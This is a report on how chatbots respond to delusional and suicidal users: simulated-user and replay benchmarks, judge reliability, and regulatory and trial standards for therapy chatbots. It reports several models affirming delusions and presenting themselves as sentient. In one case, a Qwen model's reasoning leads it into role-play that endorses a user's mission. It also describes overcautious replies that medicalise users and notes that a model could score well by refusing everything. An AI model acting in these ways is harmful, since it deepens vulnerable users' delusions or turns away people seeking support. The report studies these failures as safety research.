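When a user is both delusional and suicidal, most tests can't show which of the two makes a chatbot respond badly. Aquilina and colleagues separated the two effects. They used a language model to create 30 fictional people from 40 public reports of delusions that chatbots had reinforced. Another model played each person in 16-turn conversations, in which the person's distress rose from none to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. Each person appeared in two versions with the same pattern of distress, one with a delusion and one without. The study tested six chatbots in a total of 4,200 conversations, and a language model scored their replies.

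Without a delusion in the conversation, every chatbot confirmed false beliefs in fewer than 6% of turns. With one, the results diverged:

| Chatbot | Turns that confirmed the delusion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | under 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B | 53% to 61% |

The three weakest models were also less likely to direct a suicidal or violent user to help when the user had a delusion. OLMo directed the user to help at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion but in only 22% of those with one, and Qwen did so in 37% and 11%. The models still detected the distress. When the researchers told them to assess it before replying, they rated it as at least moderate almost as often in the conversations with delusions (88% to 99% of the last four turns) as in those without (94% to 100%). GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger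 Llama model intervened more often when the user had a delusion.

Aquilina and colleagues think that each premise a model leaves unchallenged makes it harder for the model to object later. In conversations involving delusions, longer runs of accepting the user's premises were associated with fewer interventions (a correlation of −0.44), whereas in conversations without delusions they were associated with slightly more (0.26). This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model that is bad at spotting delusions would both accept more premises and intervene less.

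They also tried to fix the four weaker models. Telling a model to assess the user's distress did not reduce its confirmation of delusions. Telling it to check for delusions and then draft advice on how to respond did reduce it, but the check was unreliable. OLMo missed 80% of the turns with a delusion, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns without one.

Because the conversations were paired, this is the clearest evidence that delusional content itself can stop a model from responding properly to suicidal users. It applies mainly to small models that developers can download and build into their own products, including therapy apps. The weak point is the simulated users, who held only three kinds of delusion, none of them about persecution. Their conversations were also short, at 16 turns, compared with the real cases.

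### Replayed conversations in DelusionEval

DelusionEval uses the real logs. Moore and colleagues took 589 conversation histories from 18 of the participants, each up to 20 messages long, and eight members of the team checked them by hand. For each user message, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 scores the reply, which is then discarded. The next test goes back to the original transcript, so every model is tested on the same conversations.

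The judge looks for 16 behaviours: five kinds of sycophancy, four linked to delusions, three that suggest a relationship with the user, two that facilitate harm and two that discourage it. It gives each reply a score from 0 to 10, and the reply counts as showing the behaviour if the score reaches a cutoff between 5 and 9, depending on the behaviour. A model's result for one behaviour is the number of replies that showed it, divided by the number of replies scored:

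$$S = \frac{\sum_{h} \sum_{u=1}^{U_h} s_{h,u}}{\sum_{h} U_h}$$

Here h is a conversation history, U_h is the number of replies scored in it, and s is 1 if a reply reached the cutoff and 0 otherwise. If a model shows the behaviour in 4 of 10 replies in one history and 2 of 5 in another, its result is 6/15, or 40%.

Across the four delusion-linked behaviours, the rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 50.3% for GPT-4o, which the team ran again on the same histories. The results for individual behaviours are more informative:

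| | Endorses a delusion | Presents itself as sentient | Mystical talk of awakening or consciousness | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 51.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 68.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.4% | 80.6% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 85.3% | 37.4% |
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 92.6% | 28.0% |

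Most of GPT-5.4's combined figure of 15.6% comes from mystical talk. The model almost never endorsed a delusion outright, whereas GPT-4o did so in more than a third of its replies. A reader who saw only the combined figure would underestimate this large improvement for people who use OpenAI's models.

#### Newer, larger and reasoning models

The combined rate did not fall steadily with newer models. It rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell with GPT-5.4. Larger models did not reliably have lower rates either. GPT-5.4 Mini had a lower rate (11.2%) than the full GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher rate (64.1%) than the smaller Flash-Lite (56.0%).

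Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before it replied lowered its rate by 2.6 percentage points, with an interval from a 5.5-point reduction to a 0.4-point increase. A model can also use its reasoning to justify reinforcing a delusion. When one user wanted to travel the world urging people to honour their AI's autonomy, a Qwen model reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but then treated the conversation as role-play and replied that this was the mission it was born for.

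DelusionEval did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or other models that have since replaced the ones it tested. Results from the releases in between, though not specific to delusions, are a reason not to assume that newer models do better. Anthropic found some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, which it says it largely fixed by changing the system instructions on its own website. A therapy app built on either model would not automatically get that fix. Anthropic also reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

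#### Longer conversations

The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 with more of the original conversation as context. It failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time in the standard test and 41.1% of the time with 350 additional earlier messages. On average, each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-linked behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. These estimates adjust for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, so the model was probably not just copying them.

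The increase from 30.0% to 41.1% is less certain than it looks because the two figures come from different sets of conversations. Only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages qualified for the longer test, and people who talk for that long may be in deeper trouble. The team repeated the analysis on a constant set of conversations for delusion-linked behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. The histories for discouraging self-harm came from only six people, and the team tested only GPT-5.4 this way. Still, testing only short conversations probably shows a model at its best.

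### How far to trust the scores

The researchers chose histories in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, usually from the worst tenth for the behaviour in question. A rate of 15.6% therefore does not mean that 15.6% of GPT-5.4's everyday replies are linked to delusions. Selection also affects comparisons with the original replies, most of which GPT-4o wrote. When the team ran GPT-4o again, the combined rate fell from 86.2% to 50.3%. Part of that fall is probably regression to the mean, so the rerun is a fairer baseline for a new model than the original replies.

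The rerun also lacked ChatGPT's hidden instructions and its memory of other conversations, which may have made the original replies worse. Most tests have this limitation because they reach the model through the API, the connection that software developers use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the public chat interfaces in 56 conversations of 20 turns.

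Replay tests also leave out how the user would react to the tested model's replies. If GPT-5.4 had questioned the belief at the first message, the real user might have dropped it, argued or left, but the next test still uses the conversation in which the original chatbot agreed. A model may therefore be tested on conversations it would never have got into. This may help explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns with simulated users but endorsed them in 11.9% of its replies in DelusionEval, though the two tests also define the behaviour differently.

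The self-harm figures are also easy to misread because the formula counts every reply in a selected history, including replies to messages that were not about suicide. A failure rate of 30.0% therefore does not mean that GPT-5.4 ignored 30% of suicidal messages.

#### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

In the transcript study, the Gemini judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 77.9% of 560 messages. Some of that agreement is due to chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Gemini's kappa was a moderate 0.566. GPT-5.1, the judge in DelusionEval, had an accuracy of 79.8% and a kappa of 0.509 on the 16 behaviours. Agreement among the human raters was only slightly higher (0.613, on a similar measure), so some of the disagreement arises because the behaviours are hard to define.

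If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct its count. Sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves alone. The observed rate combines the bad replies it catches with the acceptable ones it wrongly flags:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

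Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. An observed rate of 15.6% then becomes (0.156 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1), or about 9%, and GPT-4o's 50.3% becomes about 67%. The judge's errors would therefore make the gap between the two models look smaller than it is, because they are mostly false alarms when bad replies are rare and mostly misses when bad replies are common.

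The error rates have to come from the same judge, measured on a random sample of the kind of replies being scored. On randomly chosen messages, Gemini had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.88, which would correct the 15.6% to about 6%. Across all 560 messages, half of which Gemini had already flagged, its specificity was only 0.69, which would give an impossible negative rate. Even the figures from the random messages are for Gemini judging older models' replies, not GPT-5.1 judging GPT-5.4's. To correct GPT-5.4's result properly, people would need to label a random sample of its own replies. This would also show whether GPT-5.1 is lenient towards a model from the same company.

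### Why a good score is not enough

A model that never endorses a delusion in these tests meets a sensible minimum requirement, but the result doesn't show that patients who use it will stay well. Nobody has established how much a given reply changes a person's conviction, or how many agreeable replies it takes to make someone ill. Hospital records suggest such cases are rare, so even a large improvement in a model's score might have no visible effect on admissions. Moore and colleagues caution against treating strong performance as evidence that a model is clinically safe.

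A model can also score well by being useless. One that answered every message with "I can't discuss this" would have a perfect record on sycophancy and delusions. The small model Qwen3.5-9B is a partial example. It had one of the lowest rates of delusion-linked behaviour in DelusionEval, about 13%, but it discouraged harm in only 5% of the replies where it should have.

DelusionEval counts some ordinary kindness as sycophancy. When a user announced 30 days of sobriety, GPT-5.4 Nano congratulated them and asked what had helped. The judge gave that reply 10 out of 10 for positive affirmation, which raised the model's sycophancy score. Training a model to minimise that score would make it unpleasant to confide in.

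Coldness may also cause clinical harm. Guidance on psychosis advises clinicians to acknowledge a patient's distress without endorsing the belief behind it, and warns that blunt confrontation can make the patient defensive and damage the relationship. In the 30-day script, Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the user as a clinical case on day 3 and advised disengaging from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues count this as a failure, which they call premature medicalisation. Their judgement is debatable, since the imaginary user was becoming psychotic and early treatment helps. But a real user who gets that reply to a mildly odd remark may move to a more agreeable chatbot.

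False alarms affect far more people than missed delusions do. If one conversation in 1,000 involved a delusion and a model wrongly treated 5% of the others as delusional, it would tell about 50 people that they may be unwell for every person who has a delusion. Tests should therefore include harmless conversations that resemble delusional ones, such as a novelist developing a prophet character or a believer describing an answered prayer, and mark a model down for refusing or diagnosing.

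Testers should also score warmth, though this is harder to automate. In *Lost in Delusion*, the automated judge's agreement with people was 0.72 to 0.82 on the safety measures, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.31 on whether a reply dismissed the user's feelings. The human raters agreed with one another even less on that question (0.27), so testers would first have to define what counts as dismissive.

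## A standard for judging claims of benefit and safety

A developer can run a careful trial, or pass a hard test of its chatbot's replies, and still advertise more than the result supports. Two kinds of rules are relevant here. Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose about a study, whatever its quality. Evidence rules, mostly from regulators, set how much proof a company needs before it may sell a product as a treatment. Reporting guidelines for chatbot research are now fairly detailed, but regulators are still deciding what to require of generative chatbots.

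### Reporting guidelines

ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) describes the current CONSORT guidance on randomised trials as a 30-item checklist and a diagram of how many participants reached each stage. New items include data sharing, conflicts of interest and how investigators assessed harms. Under the *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), investigators report how many people in each group were assigned, received the treatment and entered the main analysis, and they explain every loss. They also describe the treatment and comparison that participants actually received, and how closely participants stuck to them. The ChatMind trial report gives different dropout numbers in its text and table, and one consistent diagram would have helped its readers.

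CONSORT-AI, an extension for trials of AI, appeared in 2020. It adds items on the software version, how people interacted with the software and how investigators analysed its errors. It predates today's generative chatbots, so researchers must work out for themselves how to describe hidden instructions, memory or safety filters. Many don't even report the product's version.

CHART, published in 2025, is a guideline for studies that test the health advice generative chatbots give. It suits tests of replies better than trials of treatment. Researchers using it report the name and version of each chatbot, whether they had a protocol, and where others can find the data. Reporting these details honestly is useful to readers but does not make a study stronger. In one completed form, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, researchers who had compared five chatbots wrote "N/A"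 beside the item for a study protocol.

The same is true of trials. A developer could test its chatbot on 30 people against a waiting list, have its own staff analyse the results, and comply with every item of CONSORT by disclosing all this. The guidelines set no minimum number of participants and no preferred comparison group because they are meant to give readers the facts needed to apply some other standard.

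### What regulators ask for

#### The FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. By November 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

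The November 2025 meeting provides the closest thing to an official view of how to design a trial of such a product. The FDA asked its outside advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who had refused therapy. The committee wanted stronger comparisons than waiting lists, few exclusions, and outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as daily functioning. It also wanted to know how often the device would miss a safety problem, and it favoured starting under a clinician's supervision. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials "over a substantial duration of time" before the device was sold without a prescription.

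The committee was much more worried about a version that would diagnose and treat people without a clinician, and about use by anyone aged 21 or under. It wanted specialists to run large trials in children and adolescents.

This advice is sensible and addresses most of the weaknesses found in published trials. However, it is only advice, and it is vague where a developer would most like to cut costs. The committee did not specify which comparison to use, how large a benefit would be enough, or how many months count as a substantial duration.

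The FDA's next step, in August 2026, was a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is explicitly neither guidance nor policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises its main ideas. The agency would judge risk on two scales: how much the software does on its own, and how bad the consequences of a wrong answer could be. Testing would have two parts, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The first is benchmarking, in which the device answers a fixed set of test cases. The second is clinical confirmation, which could range from running the device silently alongside ordinary care to a prospective study with patients.

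That range matters for a therapy chatbot because tests with actors playing patients might show that it replies appropriately, but only a comparison of real patients can show that they recover faster. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the FDA's paper does not settle how much testing each level of risk requires or which products count as devices. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. Patients, providers and companies had sent the agency hundreds of comments by early November, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

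The FDA does have final rules on software updates, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A company can submit a plan with its application that describes the changes it expects to make. It can then make those changes without applying again, although other changes may still require a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. This works well for updates the company controls, but less well when a therapy app runs on another firm's model, which that firm may alter or withdraw at any time. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such changes, for instance through contracts. It also suggests evaluating the finished product as users will encounter it, not just the underlying model, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating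 GenAI devices*.

#### The UK and the American Psychological Association

In Britain, sufficiently complex software that treats a mental health condition has to meet the standards for medical devices, according to Health Business' *MHRA launches new guidance on digital mental health technologies*. The MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, is working on these products with NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments to use.

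The most relevant British document is a standard that the British Standards Institution plans to publish in early 2027, after consulting on it in June 2026. MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* describes it as covering how to design the main trial of a digital mental health product, including the choice of control group, the outcomes and the length of follow-up. If it is specific, it could fill most of the gaps that the FDA's advisers left. It will consist of recommendations, though, so its effect will depend largely on whether regulators and buyers insist on it. The MHRA has also made it clearer that people can report problems with these products through the Yellow Card scheme, which Britons already use to report side effects of medicines.

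The American Psychological Association has called for stricter rules but has not said what a trial should contain, at least in its testimony to the FDA's committee. Its representative, Vaile Wright, wanted stronger evidence both before and after release, and a public list of the digital mental health products that the FDA has cleared. Such a list would help patients, though it would not currently include any generative chatbots.

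### Matching the claim to the evidence

A single grade for a trial does little to help someone judge an advertisement. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, gives the Therabot trial the top evidence rating, "1 (Excellent)", but the trial was excellent evidence for one claim and no evidence for some others. It is more useful to start with the claim and identify the least evidence that could support it.

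The table below is a proposal that no regulator has adopted. Each claim should state the version tested, the kind of people who used it and how long investigators followed them.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Users like it" | Ratings from a random sample of everyone who started, including people who quit | Whether anyone feels better |
| "Users improve" | Scores before and after from nearly everyone who started, with the number who got worse | Whether the chatbot caused the improvement |
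| "Better than waiting" | A registered randomised trial against a waiting list, with everyone analysed in their assigned group and a result that survives plausible assumptions about missing scores | Whether something else would have helped as much |
| "Better than a free alternative" | The same kind of trial against a named alternative, with equal reminders and staff contact | Whether it matches a therapist |
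| "As good as therapy" | An independent non-inferiority trial against competent therapy, with a margin set beforehand and a third group to show that the therapy worked | Whether this holds for people the trial excluded |
| "Safe for a stated group" | The same active checks for harm in users and a comparison group, all of them people of the stated kind, with an upper limit on the rate of each serious harm | Harms too rare or too slow for the trial |
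| "Does not reinforce delusions" | Replay tests and long simulated conversations with the released version, repeated after each update, with people checking the scores | Whether users stay well |

The first five claims can be roughly ranked, but the two safety claims don't belong in that ranking. A chatbot could be as good as therapy on average and still be dangerous for a few users, or it could be harmless without helping anyone.

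Nobody can prove that a chatbot never causes harm, so both safety claims need to specify a rate of harm. Suppose investigators check the hospital records of 560 chatbot users and find no psychiatric emergencies. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. A clinician might accept that uncertainty for people with severe depression, many of whom would have had a crisis anyway, but not for mildly stressed students.

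The claim about delusions is even harder to support than the table suggests. If a chatbot never fails in test conversations from 300 different people, its failure rate in conversations of that kind could still be 1%. DelusionEval's histories come from only 18 people, and replies to the same person tend to succeed or fail together, so the set is much less informative than its size suggests. For now, an accurate claim would be something like "endorsed a delusion in 2% of replies on this test".

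Claims of benefit are arguably too easy to earn. With a 5% significance level, a useless chatbot has a 2.5% chance of appearing better than its comparison in a single trial, and bias can raise that chance considerably. A regulator could reasonably ask for two trials. People with no stake in the product should run the second, because repeating a biased trial mostly repeats the bias.

### A model protocol

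The trial outlined here is meant to test whether a generative chatbot relieves depression better than a free alternative. This is the most useful claim to test for most buyers, because nearly everyone with a phone already has the free alternative.

#### Before anyone enrols

The developer supplies one version of the complete product, including its filters, instructions and reminders, and agrees to make only urgent safety fixes and to log them. Independent testers then run replay tests and simulated conversations on that version. A reasonable minimum is that the product does no worse than the best general-purpose chatbot, since participants could be talking to that one instead. An absolute pass mark would be hard to justify when nobody knows how much each bad reply matters. The tests should include harmless conversations, so that a chatbot can't pass by refusing to talk.

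The investigators register the plan before enrolment. It names one primary outcome, such as the PHQ-9 score after eight weeks, and sets the score at six months as the test of whether a benefit lasts. It also states how the investigators will handle missing scores, which harms they will look for, and under what conditions they will stop the trial.

The investigators admit adults with at least moderate depression and exclude as few people as safety allows. The FDA's advisers wanted participants who resemble real patients, which conflicts with protecting people in acute danger. The investigators can exclude people who need emergency care, for example, but then the developer can't claim the product is safe for those people. People with a history of psychosis need a separate trial with closer supervision.

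#### Groups and numbers

One group gets the chatbot, and the other gets an active control, either a current general-purpose chatbot or a workbook with the same exercises. Both groups get the same reminders and the same contact with staff. If the control is another chatbot, the two chatbots can have the same interface, so participants might not know which one they are using.

To detect an effect of 0.2, the trial needs final scores from 392 people per group. If 30% will probably drop out, it should enrol

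$$\frac{392}{1 - 0.30} = 560$$

people in each group, or 1,120 in all. This is ambitious but realistic. The Kai trial was nearly as large, and the Mindsurf trial in Mexico was larger.

The allowance for dropout may be slightly too small at six months, because app trials lose an average of 35.5% of participants over longer periods. That would leave 361 people per group, still enough to detect an effect of 0.21. Adjusting for starting scores would more than make up for the loss, because it multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between starting and final scores. If r is 0.5, 294 people per group would be enough.

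Recruiting extra participants doesn't remove the bias from dropout, so the investigators also keep contacting people who stop using either product and report a tipping-point analysis.

A smaller third group that gets only usual care guards against a tie in which neither product works. Let n be the number of people in that group who give final scores. To detect an effect of 0.3 against usual care, the standard error has to be no more than 0.3 / 2.8, so

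$$\frac{1}{392} + \frac{1}{n} = \left(\frac{0.3}{2.8}\right)^2 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n \approx 112$$

With 30% dropout, that means enrolling 160 more people.

#### Outcomes, analysis and harms

Participants complete the questionnaires every two weeks at first. At six months, clinicians interview a random sample of participants without knowing which group each person was assigned to. Interviewing 200 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. The trial also measures daily functioning and, with participants' permission, uses records to track sick leave and use of care.

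Statisticians outside the company hold the data and decide how to analyze them before learning which group is which. Their contract lets them publish whatever they find.

Staff ask every group the same questions, on the same schedule, about suicidal thoughts, mania, odd beliefs, sleep and dependence. If participants agree at the start, the investigators can check every participant's health records, including those of people who stopped answering. An independent safety board sees each group's results as they come in. If the chatbot will run without human supervision, the trial has to include an unsupervised period, with the same crisis cover the final product will have.

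#### After release

The company reruns the tests after every update and has clinicians read a random sample of conversations each month. It publishes the number of serious harms reported to it and the number of users, because readers need both to judge how often such harms are reported.

Speakers at the FDA's meeting disagreed about who should do this testing. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, argued that models change so fast that developers must do it themselves, while the FDA audits their methods. Leo Anthony Celi and a colleague from MIT wanted companies to open their systems so outside researchers and patients could run their own tests. The two proposals are compatible. Developers can test more quickly, but they have the most to lose from a bad result, so outsiders should be able to check their figures without asking permission.

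### Three trials judged by this standard

Therabot's trial supports the claim that using the chatbot is better than waiting for it. Over eight weeks, American adults with marked symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating improved more with the chatbot than similar people who were waiting for access. Staff monitored the chatbot's messages during that time.

The trial of Kai also supports the claim "better than waiting". Mildly distressed Israeli university students had lower anxiety and depression scores after 12 weeks with the chatbot than students on the waiting list.

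The trial of Rosie, the maternal health chatbot, supports none of the claims that the chatbot benefits mood. At most, it shows that after a year's access, mostly healthy mothers had average anxiety and depression scores within about a point of those of mothers in a book club.

### People who have no other help

A serious objection to all this is that it could keep a useful product from people who have nothing else. Someone who faces a year's wait for a therapist may not care whether a chatbot beats a workbook. Caroline Pearson, whose institute reviews digital health products for insurers and employers, told the FDA's committee that digital tools help most when people are getting no other care. (John Torous, a member of the committee, worried that many of the underlying studies had used waiting lists or inactive controls. Pearson accepted the point and offered to share the results separated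 by type of control.)

The delay need not be long. The Kai trial followed students for about six months, and its results appeared roughly a year after the first students enrolled. The standard also restricts only what a company may claim, so a chatbot that has passed its safety tests could be available while the larger trial runs, provided that nobody advertises it as a proven treatment.

Staged evidence would make this arrangement formal. A possible sequence is:

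| Stage | Evidence so far | Permitted use | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests of replies and a small supervised study | Limited numbers, with a clinician responsible for each patient | "Users like it" or "users improve", if the data show it |
| 2 | A randomised trial against waiting or usual care | More patients, still with clinical supervision | "Better than waiting" or "better than usual care" |
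| 3 | The full protocol, including a period without supervision | General release to the kinds of people tested | Whatever the trial supports |

The FDA is already trying something similar. Its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets selected companies offer an unauthorised device to patients under a clinician's care if they collect data on how the patients fare. The agency expects the companies to apply for authorisation eventually. According to MedTech Dive, two mental health companies joined in August 2026. SonderMind's app accompanies therapy or medication and is not for people with suicidality, mania, psychosis or PTSD. Limbic's Unpacked, a different product from the Limbic app that did no better than a workbook, is an AI voice that delivers CBT by telephone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that sessions last 20 minutes, that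 clinicians review their content and can take over, and that the service works on a landline.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot for digital health devices gets the supervision right, and *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) openly warns that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in question. But the pilot's data requirements are weak, because its published terms don't require a comparison group. This is a particular problem because the linked Medicare payment scheme rewards improvement, so a company could be paid partly for regression to the mean. The FDA may also waive its usual rules on informed consent and ethics review, which is hard to defend for an experimental treatment for depression.

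A lottery would fix the data problem at little cost. New services usually can't take everyone at once. If 2,000 people apply for 1,000 places and the places are assigned at random, the people still waiting form a comparison group. With nearly complete data, that comparison could detect an effect of about 0.13, as well as a doubling in the number of patients who get worse. Where a lottery among patients is impractical, clinics can begin offering the service in random order. This is called a stepped-wedge design, and Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, mentioned it at the FDA's meeting.

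The greater risk is that companies never leave the first stage. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later. Lenz adds that the agency has long been willing in principle, but reluctant in practice, to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards. Each stage should therefore have an expiry date, and a company should stop taking new patients if the results of the next trial are not out by then.

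### Chatbots that make no medical claim

The standard does not apply to a company that makes no claims. ChatGPT and its competitors are not sold as treatments, so their makers do not have to prove a benefit. The FDA's committee excluded them from its discussion from the start and considered only products intended for mental health conditions.

Specialised products can avoid scrutiny in a similar way. The FDA is lenient with low-risk products for "general wellness", and Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) includes claims to promote relaxation or manage stress among its examples. Two apps with identical conversations could therefore face very different rules if one promises to treat anxiety and the other to ease stress. In Britain, too, products classed as wellbeing tools may not have been through the checks for medical devices, according to Health Tech World's *MHRA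 issues digital health app guidance*.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping such a boundary. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, told the committee that these products can stay low-risk under existing rules because their users are repeatedly told that the products can't diagnose anyone. It would also be excessive to require a clinical trial of every program that can respond kindly to someone having a bad day. But Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, objected that users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. A disclaimer doesn't change who uses the chatbot, and the people who most need the warning may be the least likely to heed it.

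Duties could instead depend on actual use. If many people turn to a product for mental health support, its maker would have to show that it handles them safely, however the product is marketed. The threshold should be a number of people, not a share of users. A general-purpose chatbot with 100 million users, 1% of whom confide in it, supports a million people, while a therapy app might have only 50,000 users. A rule based on shares would cover the app and miss the chatbot. Regulators could estimate the numbers from surveys like those by Pew and KFF, without reading anyone's conversations.

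Above the threshold, the safety parts of the standard would apply, but not the parts about benefit. The company would test how each major version responds to delusions and suicidal thoughts, and publish the results. It would let outside researchers test the product as ordinary users experience it, with its memory and hidden instructions in place. It would give users, relatives and clinicians a way to report harm, and let independent clinicians check its estimates of how many users are in crisis. If it advertised that people feel better after talking to its chatbot, it would also need the evidence the standard requires for that claim.

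This approach has drawbacks. Nobody can count the users of a model that people download and run themselves, so the duties would have to fall on whoever offers it as a service. The approach may also need new laws. The FDA's discussion paper explicitly does not address whether the agency has the authority to carry out the ideas in it, and those ideas concern only medical devices.

The worst outcome would be for companies to respond by blocking all discussion of feelings. Some users would go to a less careful chatbot, and others would lose the only place where they talk about their problems. So companies should also report how often their chatbots turn distressed people away.
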